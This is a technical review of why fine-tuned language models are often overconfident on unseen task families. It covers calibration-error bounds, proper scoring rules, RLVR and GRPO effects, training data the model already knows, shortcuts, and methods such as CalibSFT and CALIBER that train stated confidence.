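A model's confidence can stay reliable even when its accuracy drops. Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 80% of questions correctly on its training tasks and 55% on a new task family. If its confidence also falls by 25 points, users still know how far to trust its answers. But confidence usually falls by less, or not at all, so expected calibration error (ECE) rises. Ordinary training does nothing to lower confidence on tasks outside the training data, and some kinds of fine-tuning raise it.

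### The least that calibration error can be

When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the gaps cancel in the overall averages but not in ECE, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)\Big| = |\bar a - \bar c|,$$

where $\bar a$ is the accuracy and $\bar c$ the mean confidence over all answers. The two sides are equal unless the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

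Suppose accuracy falls from 80% on the trained tasks to 55% on new ones, while mean confidence falls only from 82% to 78%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so it is at least 0.02 on the trained tasks and at least 0.23 on the new ones. If ECE equals that gap in both cases, it grows more than elevenfold. The increase is 21 percentage points, which is less than the 25 points of accuracy lost because confidence also fell by 4 points.

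If every answer has a confidence of 100%, all the answers land in one bin, and ECE is exactly the error rate, $1 - \bar a$, the pattern seen earlier in the RLVR model trained on HotpotQA. For ECE to rise by more points than accuracy falls, at least one of these things has to happen:

- Mean confidence rises.
- Mean confidence falls by more than twice as many points as accuracy, which leaves the model underconfident.
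- The model becomes more overconfident on some answers and more underconfident on others, which moves ECE further above the bound.

ECE can be well above the bound. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, and measured its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Mean confidence was about 50% and accuracy was 54%, so the bound was below 0.05, but ECE was 0.19. Confidence was close to 0 for half the answers, of which 24% were right, and close to 100% for the other half, of which 85% were right.

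More often, confidence hardly changes when accuracy falls. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several instruction-tuned models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested them on other multiple-choice questions. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. The table shows this sum, with all figures in percentages, for OpenBookQA and for psychology questions, on which accuracy was lowest.

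| Model | OpenBookQA: accuracy | ECE | Sum | Psychology: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 84.8 | 11.2 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 23.4 | 96.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 73.6 | 20.9 | 94.5 | 63.6 | 30.4 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.6 | 8.5 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 15.1 | 98.4 |

Accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower on psychology questions than on the questions the models had trained on, but the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) changed by less than one point. If the models were overconfident throughout, this sum equals their mean confidence, which was therefore almost the same on both sets of questions. For Llama3-8B, ECE rose by slightly more points than accuracy fell on all six of the other datasets, which suggests that its confidence went up a little. The other two models gave mixed results.

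### What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and where

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimise the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token of the training text. The log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so one might expect this training to produce a calibrated model.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, work out when it does. The argument is easiest to follow with the squared error. Let $f$ be the confidence in an answer, $z$ the outcome (1 for correct and 0 for wrong), and $r(v)$ the share of correct answers among those with confidence $v$. Changing every confidence $v$ to $r(v)$ lowers the expected error on the training distribution $P$ by exactly

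$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(f - z)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_P\big[(r(f) - z)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(f - r(f))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the confidence is calibrated. So if no relabelling of the confidences can lower the loss, the model is calibrated on $P$, even if it is not very accurate. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for relabellings that change smoothly with the confidence. They suggest that large neural networks are often calibrated because a few extra layers could carry out such a relabelling, so a well-trained network probably already includes any that would lower the loss.

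A simpler model may not be able to match the true probabilities. In one example, half the data belong to class 0, with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half belong to class 1, with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the two classes are equally likely. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to these data, and just below 1 the best such curve gives class 1 a probability of about 80%, although the true probability is 50%. Logistic regression could also produce a flat line at 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

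Every expectation in this argument is an average over $P$. Suppose a model is 90% confident on its training tasks and is right 90% of the time. On a new task family, it is still 90% confident but is right only 55% of the time. Lowering its confidence there to 55% would improve its Brier score on the new tasks by $0.35^2$, or about 0.12. But the training data contain no examples of those tasks, so the training loss would not change. The two rules for telling stars from moons had the same training loss for the same reason. The model's confidence on new tasks depends on how its network extends what it learned, and the training loss does not correct mistakes there.

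Even on familiar tasks, the guarantee holds only if the relabelling can't lower the loss on new examples, so a low training loss is not enough. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets perfectly, so they could reach a very low training loss while their loss on new pictures could still be reduced. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often train on them several times.

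*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models' answers, grouping them by meaning so that different wordings of one fact count together. It predicts that log-loss training will calibrate a model's confidence in these meanings if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each one. This applies only to data like the training data. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out.

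### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers built from ReLU units become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

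Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region, and the score for class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The lead of the highest score over the others therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the network turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. If the lead with two classes is $0.5\alpha$, for example, confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 92% at $\alpha = 5$ and over 99% at $\alpha = 10$. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature only delays the rise.

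The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply even to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It applies even less to language models, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and its input values can't be made arbitrarily large. Most current language models also rescale their activations in every layer and contain functions that aren't piecewise linear. And a new kind of task isn't necessarily far from the training data, since a translation request, for example, uses mostly familiar words. The theorem shows that high confidence need not mean a familiar input, but it doesn't explain why a language model is overconfident on a new task.

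To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues added a second term to the training loss that penalised high confidence on images of random noise. This lowered the classifiers' confidence on noise and also on pictures from unrelated datasets. Including some examples from outside the training data in the loss, even artificial ones, can therefore lower confidence outside that data.

### Rewards that don't depend on confidence

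Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't optimise a proper scoring rule even on the training tasks. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Let $\pi$ be the probability with which it answers A. SFT on the correct answers minimises

$$-0.6\log\pi - 0.4\log(1-\pi),$$

which is smallest at $\pi = 0.6$. RLVR maximises the expected reward

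$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi,$$

which is largest at $\pi = 1$. The best policy under RLVR is to answer A every time, so the probability of the answer is 100% although it is right only 60% of the time. Xie and colleagues describe this as sharpening: repeated updates concentrate probability on any answer with even a slight advantage.

The sharpening affects token probabilities. The reward doesn't favor higher or lower stated confidence, because it depends only on whether the answer is correct. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) puts it, nothing in the objective "pushes a confident error down".

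GPT-4 is the best-known early example of a model losing calibration after pretraining. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training, the fine-tuning that turned it into an assistant, made the match much worse. Post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on what people prefer rather than on whether a checker finds the answer correct. It also involved other changes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

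*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked a more recent model, Qwen3-8B, during GRPO training. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate. So confidence can rise faster than accuracy during RLVR, but without a second run under a different reward, we can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

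Xie and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO) by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with each for 1,600 steps on data from seven question-answering and classification tasks. DPO uses pairs of responses and increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Its loss depends only on this relative change, so it doesn't tie the probability of an answer to its chance of being right.

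For classification, the researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. The table shows averages over the seven tasks.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
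| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT greatly improved calibration and also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their table supports this only in part. Both methods lowered ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which fits GRPO well, since its accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its ECE fell by 2.8. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that SFT can repair the model's confidence than that GRPO damaged it.

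The SFT data included right and wrong answers with the correct "Yes" or "No" for each, so the model trained directly on judging its answers. The GRPO data covered the same judgements, but the reward was again 1 or 0. The difference in ECE is therefore good evidence that the objective matters on trained tasks. Xie and colleagues tested only tasks that were in the training data, and they warn that confidence may be unreliable for unfamiliar questions. For unseen tasks, the best evidence that the reward matters is still the experiment by Damani and colleagues, in which a reward with a Brier term led to a much lower ECE than an ordinary RLVR reward.

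Instruction tuning made calibration worse in several of the studies described earlier, so SFT doesn't always produce calibrated models. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the model learned mathematics and trivia from its own correct answers, and the test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data.

### A flaw in how GRPO scales rewards

Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward doesn't guarantee calibration if the training algorithm distorts the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO can make a model overconfident when it predicts uncertain outcomes, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

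Consider an event with a true probability of 70%, and suppose a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, so the prediction of 90% is 0.04 above the mean. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the prediction of 90% is 0.16 below the mean. Without the division, its average score is

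$$0.7 \times 0.04 - 0.3 \times 0.16 = -0.02,$$

so training correctly favours the honest prediction. The standard deviation is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Dividing by it turns the scores into +1 and −1, and the average becomes

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4.$$

Training now favours the overconfident prediction, because the division has shrunk the large penalty for being confidently wrong.

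In the experiments, which used a logarithmic reward, standard GRPO produced overconfident predictions, and removing the division produced calibrated ones. This tests one cause directly, but only in models trained to report probabilities. In ordinary RLVR, the reward contains no probability, so removing the division would not make the reward a proper scoring rule. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events and leaves out the division, proves that the division can also make predictions too cautious or move probability from one outcome to another.

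### Training on what the model already knew

SFT can make a model overconfident when the training questions are too easy for it. Wang and colleagues had each model answer the questions in a dataset several times and used the results to sort the questions into known and unknown. They built six training sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, ranging from all unknown to all known questions, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each.

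ECE after training rose with the number of known questions in the training set, on OpenBookQA and on two other datasets, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematics problems). Replacing even a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made calibration worse. Accuracy showed no such regular trend. The researchers found the same pattern in ECE with Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and when they trained all of Llama3-8B's parameters instead of a small added set.

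Accuracy and confidence can rise at different speeds during fine-tuning. When Llama3-8B trained on questions it already knew the answers to, its accuracy on OpenBookQA levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Its mean confidence was above 85% even for wrong answers. Accuracy and confidence rose together when it trained on unknown questions. After 600 steps, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones.

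Training with log loss keeps pushing confidence up. If the right answer has probability $p$, the push to raise its score is proportional to $1 - p$, so it weakens as $p$ grows but never reaches zero. If the training set contains only questions the model answers correctly, 100% is the right confidence for all of them, and log loss, as a proper scoring rule, correctly favors it. The model then becomes overconfident when it meets questions it can't answer, because its training data included none.

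Wang and colleagues varied the share of known questions while keeping the training set the same size, so they tested a cause and not just a correlation. But the known questions were also easier for the model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of difficulty. Deleting a quarter of the known questions from real training sets improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so simply deleting them is not a reliable fix.

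CogCalib, the researchers' own method, keeps all the examples but treats them differently. During training, it counts an example as known if its loss is below a threshold, and it adds a penalty for high confidence to those examples only:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} + \alpha\, I\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}},$$

where $I$ is 1 for a known example and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. One version uses label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the right answer with a lower one. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, for instance, the target is $0.9 + 0.1/4 = 92.5\%$. Another version penalises probabilities that are concentrated on a single option.

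For Llama3-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, ordinary SFT gave an average ECE of 0.184 on the six other datasets. Label smoothing on the known examples reduced it to 0.095, and the penalty on concentrated probabilities reduced it to 0.051, with little change in accuracy. Applying the penalty to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, gave lower accuracy and worse calibration. This supports the researchers' explanation, since it matters which examples are penalized. But a lower ECE doesn't show whether the model learned which answers to doubt or only became less confident in general. The six other datasets were also all multiple-choice, so the result may not extend to tasks such as translation.

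### Shortcuts that make wrong answers look easy

A model that relies on a shortcut can be well calibrated on its training tasks and badly calibrated elsewhere. For example, a model might use only the word-overlap rule, which is right for 89% of the training pairs it applies to. If the model's confidence was always 89%, its ECE on those pairs would be 0. With the same confidence on the HANS test, where the rule is right for half the pairs, its ECE would be 0.39. On the half where the rule is wrong, its ECE would be 0.89.

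A low ECE on familiar data therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the intended rule. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) report that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and three related models on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut if the words that influenced it most were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, BERT used shortcuts in 67% of its predictions and had an ECE of 0.11, while BART used them in 54% and had an ECE of 0.22.

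The paper's evidence that models relying more on shortcuts are generally worse calibrated is weak. On TREC, a question-classification task, BERT relied on shortcuts in 97% of its predictions, the highest rate of any model, and had by far the worst ECE, 0.39. But BART relied on them in 91% of its predictions and had an ECE of only 0.02. The paper's definition of a shortcut also includes useful evidence, such as the word "awesome" in a positive review. And since the models differ in many other ways, even a consistent relationship wouldn't show that shortcuts cause poor calibration.

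*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) deliberately varies the strength of misleading correlations and tests whether a language model's confidence can still reveal its false statements. It concludes that these correlations undermine confidence-based detection, because the model stays highly confident when a strong correlation leads it to a wrong answer. Varying the correlations directly gives better evidence of a causal link than comparing existing models.

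*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring (a misleading detail). The red herrings reduced accuracy most on problems the models had rated as easy. The models recognised the very hardest problems as hard, but their ratings of the other problems were poor predictors of whether they would succeed. The red herrings caused the extra errors, because the experiment compared results with and without them. The link between the ratings and the size of the effect is only a correlation, since problems a model rates as easy may differ from the rest in other ways.

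### Too sure on hard tasks, too modest on easy ones

Models are overconfident on some kinds of task and underconfident on others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Across all six sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

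Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built another, called LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables.

| Permitted error | Mean confidence | Actual probability |
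|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and the easiest version, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long observed it in people. It arises whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. Let $p$ be the chance of being right, and suppose mean confidence is $k + bp$ with $b$ below 1. Overconfidence is then

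$$(k + bp) - p = k - (1-b)\,p,$$

which is positive for small $p$ and can become negative for large $p$. A straight line through the two rows of the table has $b = 0.56$ and $k = 0.29$, and it changes from overconfidence to underconfidence at a probability of about 66%.

A new task family usually lowers accuracy, as a harder test would. If a model's confidence changes little with difficulty, the model becomes overconfident when accuracy falls, even if fine-tuning did not raise its confidence. If the new family is very easy, the same weakness makes the model underconfident, as happened with Damani and colleagues' calibrated model on common-sense questions.

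The strength of the effect varied widely between models that were about equally good at guessing ages. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with average confidence of 80% and an average success rate of 53%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and 0.73 for the other six.

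This complicates the claim that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence, since DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company, scored 0.782. But LifeEval is an unusual test of confidence because a model can calculate the right probability from life tables, which may have been in its pretraining data. A reasoning model that does this calculation well may still be overconfident on another subject where its knowledge has gaps.

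### Ability that a model has partly lost

Factors other than difficulty can also separate accuracy from confidence. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares different ways of making models less capable: using smaller models, partly degrading a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, or storing its parameters with less precision. It also tests answers based on supplied evidence.

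Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, so a developer can't predict from accuracy alone how far a model's confidence will be off. Models were much more overconfident when their memory was partial or outdated than when they knew nothing or relied on supplied evidence. Overconfidence was most severe in narrow ranges where a model had lost much of its ability but little of its confidence.

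This finding may help explain what happens when fine-tuning causes forgetting. A model that has lost part of its knowledge of chemistry may still recognise the subject and produce a familiar kind of answer, while a model that never learned chemistry has less knowledge to draw on. This is a conjecture, because the researchers degraded memory directly and did not fine-tune a model on one task family to see what it forgot in another.

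### Which causes have researchers tested directly?

The interventions described above each change one possible cause and measure the effect on confidence, but they differ in how close they come to an unseen task family.

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Where they measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the loss covers other inputs | Hein and colleagues added noise images to training | Noise and unrelated pictures |
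| The training objective | Xie and colleagues used SFT, GRPO or DPO | The trained tasks |
| A reward that doesn't depend on confidence | Damani and colleagues added a Brier term | Trained and unseen question datasets |
| GRPO's scaling of rewards | *Uncalibrated Reasoning* removed the division | Predictions of uncertain outcomes |
| Training data the model already knew | Wang and colleagues changed the share of known questions | OpenBookQA and other multiple-choice datasets |
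| Shortcuts | *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* changed the strength of misleading correlations | Detection of false statements |
| Difficulty | Michael and colleagues changed the permitted error | LifeEval |
| Partial loss of ability | *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* degraded memory and reasoning | Models of similar accuracy |

The evidence that better-calibrated classifiers use more shortcuts is only correlational, as is the difference between reasoning and chat models on LifeEval. GPT-4's loss of calibration and the rise in Qwen3-8B's confidence come from before-and-after comparisons in which several things changed at once.

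The interventions show that each of these causes can affect confidence, but not how much each contributes when a fine-tuned model meets a new task family. Measuring that would require fine-tuning copies of one base model on the same tasks, changing one cause at a time, and testing every copy on the same held-out families. Damani and colleagues came closest to this experiment for rewards, and Wang and colleagues did for training data, using a model trained on science questions and tested on mathematics problems.

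## Does training a model to report its confidence carry over to new task families?

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to teach a model to lower its confidence on unfamiliar tasks. Developers can train confidence directly by showing the model which of its answers were right or by rewarding accurate confidence estimates. This training requires tasks with marked answers, so it helps on other tasks only if what the model learns carries over. In most of the experiments below, it also lowers expected calibration error (ECE) on unseen task families, but it often does much less to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones there.

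### Three early experiments

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in each answer. They trained it on one kind of arithmetic question and tested it on others, where its confidence remained moderately calibrated. But all the questions were arithmetic, so the experiment only tested new tasks within the family the model was trained on.

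In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. On new kinds of task, the predictions still helped somewhat in ranking questions by how likely the model was to know the answer, but they were no longer well calibrated. A user can use such predictions to decide which answers to check first, but can't assume that answers given 80% confidence will be right 80% of the time.

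Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained a model's confidence estimates on only about a thousand graded answers, so the work of grading need not rule out this kind of training.

### Finding an answer and working one out

*Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that whether this training transfers depends on the kind of task. Training on reasoning tasks often improved calibration on other reasoning tasks without lowering accuracy. The models also began to check their own work, and the length of their reasoning varied with their confidence. Training on tasks that involve retrieving or copying an answer carried over to other tasks of that kind but worsened calibration and accuracy on reasoning tasks.

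The proposed explanation is that confidence refers to different things in the two families. Suppose a user asks how many days remain to cancel a contract. The model may be unsure whether it has found the right clause, or whether it has counted the days correctly. *Confidence is Not Universal* calls the first evidence localisation uncertainty and the second reasoning uncertainty, and reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that separates the two restores transfer between the families.

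An experiment described earlier suggests that retrieval training doesn't always harm reasoning much. Damani and colleagues used their calibration reward to train a model on HotpotQA, where it has to find facts in supplied paragraphs. Its calibration on the mathematics problems of MATH-500 improved greatly, and its accuracy fell only slightly. But HotpotQA also requires combining facts, and they trained the model with reinforcement learning (RL), so either the task or the training method could explain why accuracy fell so little.

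### Why a few high values are hard to leave

RL can reward a confidence value only if the model states it. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 mostly stated confidence of 80% to 100% on school mathematics problems, often in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that newer reasoning models also mostly stated a few high values, even when their answers were wrong.

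They show mathematically how this slows learning. Suppose the model has written an answer and now chooses among the confidence values $c_1, \dots, c_K$. It states $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which depends on an internal score $\eta_i$ through the softmax function. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$, and let $J = \sum_i \pi_i u_i$ be the average reward. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

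The push towards a better value is therefore proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98 cases out of 100 and 50% in the other two. If the reward is minus the Brier score, the average reward is −0.4525 for stating 95% and −0.25 for stating 50%. The reward for stating 50% is about 0.198 above the model's overall average, so the push towards 50% is $0.02 \times 0.198$, or about 0.004. It would be almost 13 times as strong if the model stated each value half the time.

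The model must also happen to state the better value during training. If it makes eight attempts, the chance that at least one states 50% confidence is only about 15%. The formula ignores how GRPO rescales rewards within a group, which can strengthen the update when a rare value does appear. The argument therefore identifies an obstacle to learning but doesn't prove that RL must fail.

A second result gives the cost of never stating the right value. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model's confidence is always at least $\delta$ away from it, the expected Brier score is at least

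$$p(1-p) + \delta^2.$$

For $p = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.3$, that is 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an honest report.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues. ECE fell, but the model still used few different confidence values for each question. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but either way confidence fell roughly a quarter as much as accuracy.

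They also report that AUROC did not rise during this training run, but in their final tests on mathematics, RLCR raised it from 0.72 to 0.82. The narrow range of values evidently didn't stop the model from learning to give lower confidence to some of its wrong answers.

### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before RL. The starting model answers each training question 50 times. If a share $q$ of the answers is right, an answer with outcome $z$ (1 if right and 0 if wrong) gets the target confidence

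$$c^* = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 z.$$

For example, if 20 of the 50 answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.2. The average target is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, the same as the success rate. So under any proper scoring rule, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would still do best by reporting 40%.

The model always or never solves many of the questions, so 61% of the confidence targets are exactly 0 or 1. To spread out the confidences, Wang and colleagues select the same number of answers for each target value. This balancing departs from the conditions of their proof, but they report comparable calibration with and without it. They train the model's stated confidence on all the selected answers but its reasoning only on the correct ones, so it isn't trained to produce wrong solutions.

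The table shows averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight datasets outside mathematics. Most of the latter ask for facts, and one tests reasoning.

| | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unseen: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RL for correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
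| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE on the unseen datasets, but AUROC there fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence was lower overall, but it became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limited generalisation of supervised training. The result also fits the conflict between reasoning and retrieval, since the model was trained on mathematics and the unseen questions mostly require factual recall.

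Wang and colleagues tested five RL methods that train confidence, each with and without CalibSFT beforehand. On the unseen datasets, ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without CalibSFT and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. AUROC improved less, from a range of 0.62–0.70 to 0.63–0.74. With CalibSFT, every method except C3RL raised AUROC above the starting model's 0.66, although C3RL's ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.17.

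An ECE of 0.18 is still high. If the model in the last row had stated a confidence of 67.2% (its accuracy on mathematics) after every answer, its average ECE on the unseen datasets would have been at least 0.21. The trained confidence did better than this constant, but possibly not by much.

CalibSFT did help confidence follow the difficulty of whole datasets. Across the unseen datasets, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy rose from 0.51 with RLCR alone to 0.73 with CalibSFT added, though both values are imprecise because there were only eight datasets. Adding CalibSFT also improved calibration in Gemma4-E2B, a smaller model from Google, lowering its average ECE on three unseen datasets from 0.28 to 0.16.

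### One estimate before reasoning and one after

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of answering the question correctly. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right.

The two estimates have different training targets. If three of eight attempts at a question are right, the target for the estimate made before reasoning is 0.375 in all eight attempts. The target for the estimate made after reasoning is 1 for the three right answers and 0 for the others. Each estimate earns a Brier reward against its own target, and right answers earn a separate reward.

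The researchers had the same problem as Wang and colleagues. When they trained both estimates together from the start, the first estimate collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore trained the first estimate alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Both models were trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table gives results for the second estimate, and "start" refers to the model before calibration training. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains obscure factual questions.

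| Model and test | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE: start | RLCR | CALIBER | AUROC: start | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 7 billion, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 7 billion, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 30 billion, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
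| 30 billion, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 30 billion, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 30 billion, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but its AUROC barely changed. It reported lower confidence on these graduate-level science questions, but its confidence was little better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The larger model improved on both measures.

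SimpleQA is the harder test, because the models are right only about 5% of the time. Given its accuracy and ECE, the smaller model's mean confidence must have been at least 75% on mathematics and at most 35% on SimpleQA. That fall of at least 40 points is large for a model whose confidence was trained only on mathematics. But accuracy fell by 73 points, and the model's confidence would still lead a user to expect many more right answers than it gives. The AUROC on this test is also less certain, because there are so few right answers.

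Finlay and colleagues tested whether the choice of targets matters by swapping them between the two estimates. On mathematics, the training task, the swapped version of the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER (0.024 against 0.028). On the three unseen datasets, CALIBER had the lower ECE for both models. On SimpleQA, for example, the smaller model's ECE was 0.30 with CALIBER and 0.53 with the targets swapped. Testing the smaller model only on mathematics would not have shown this advantage.

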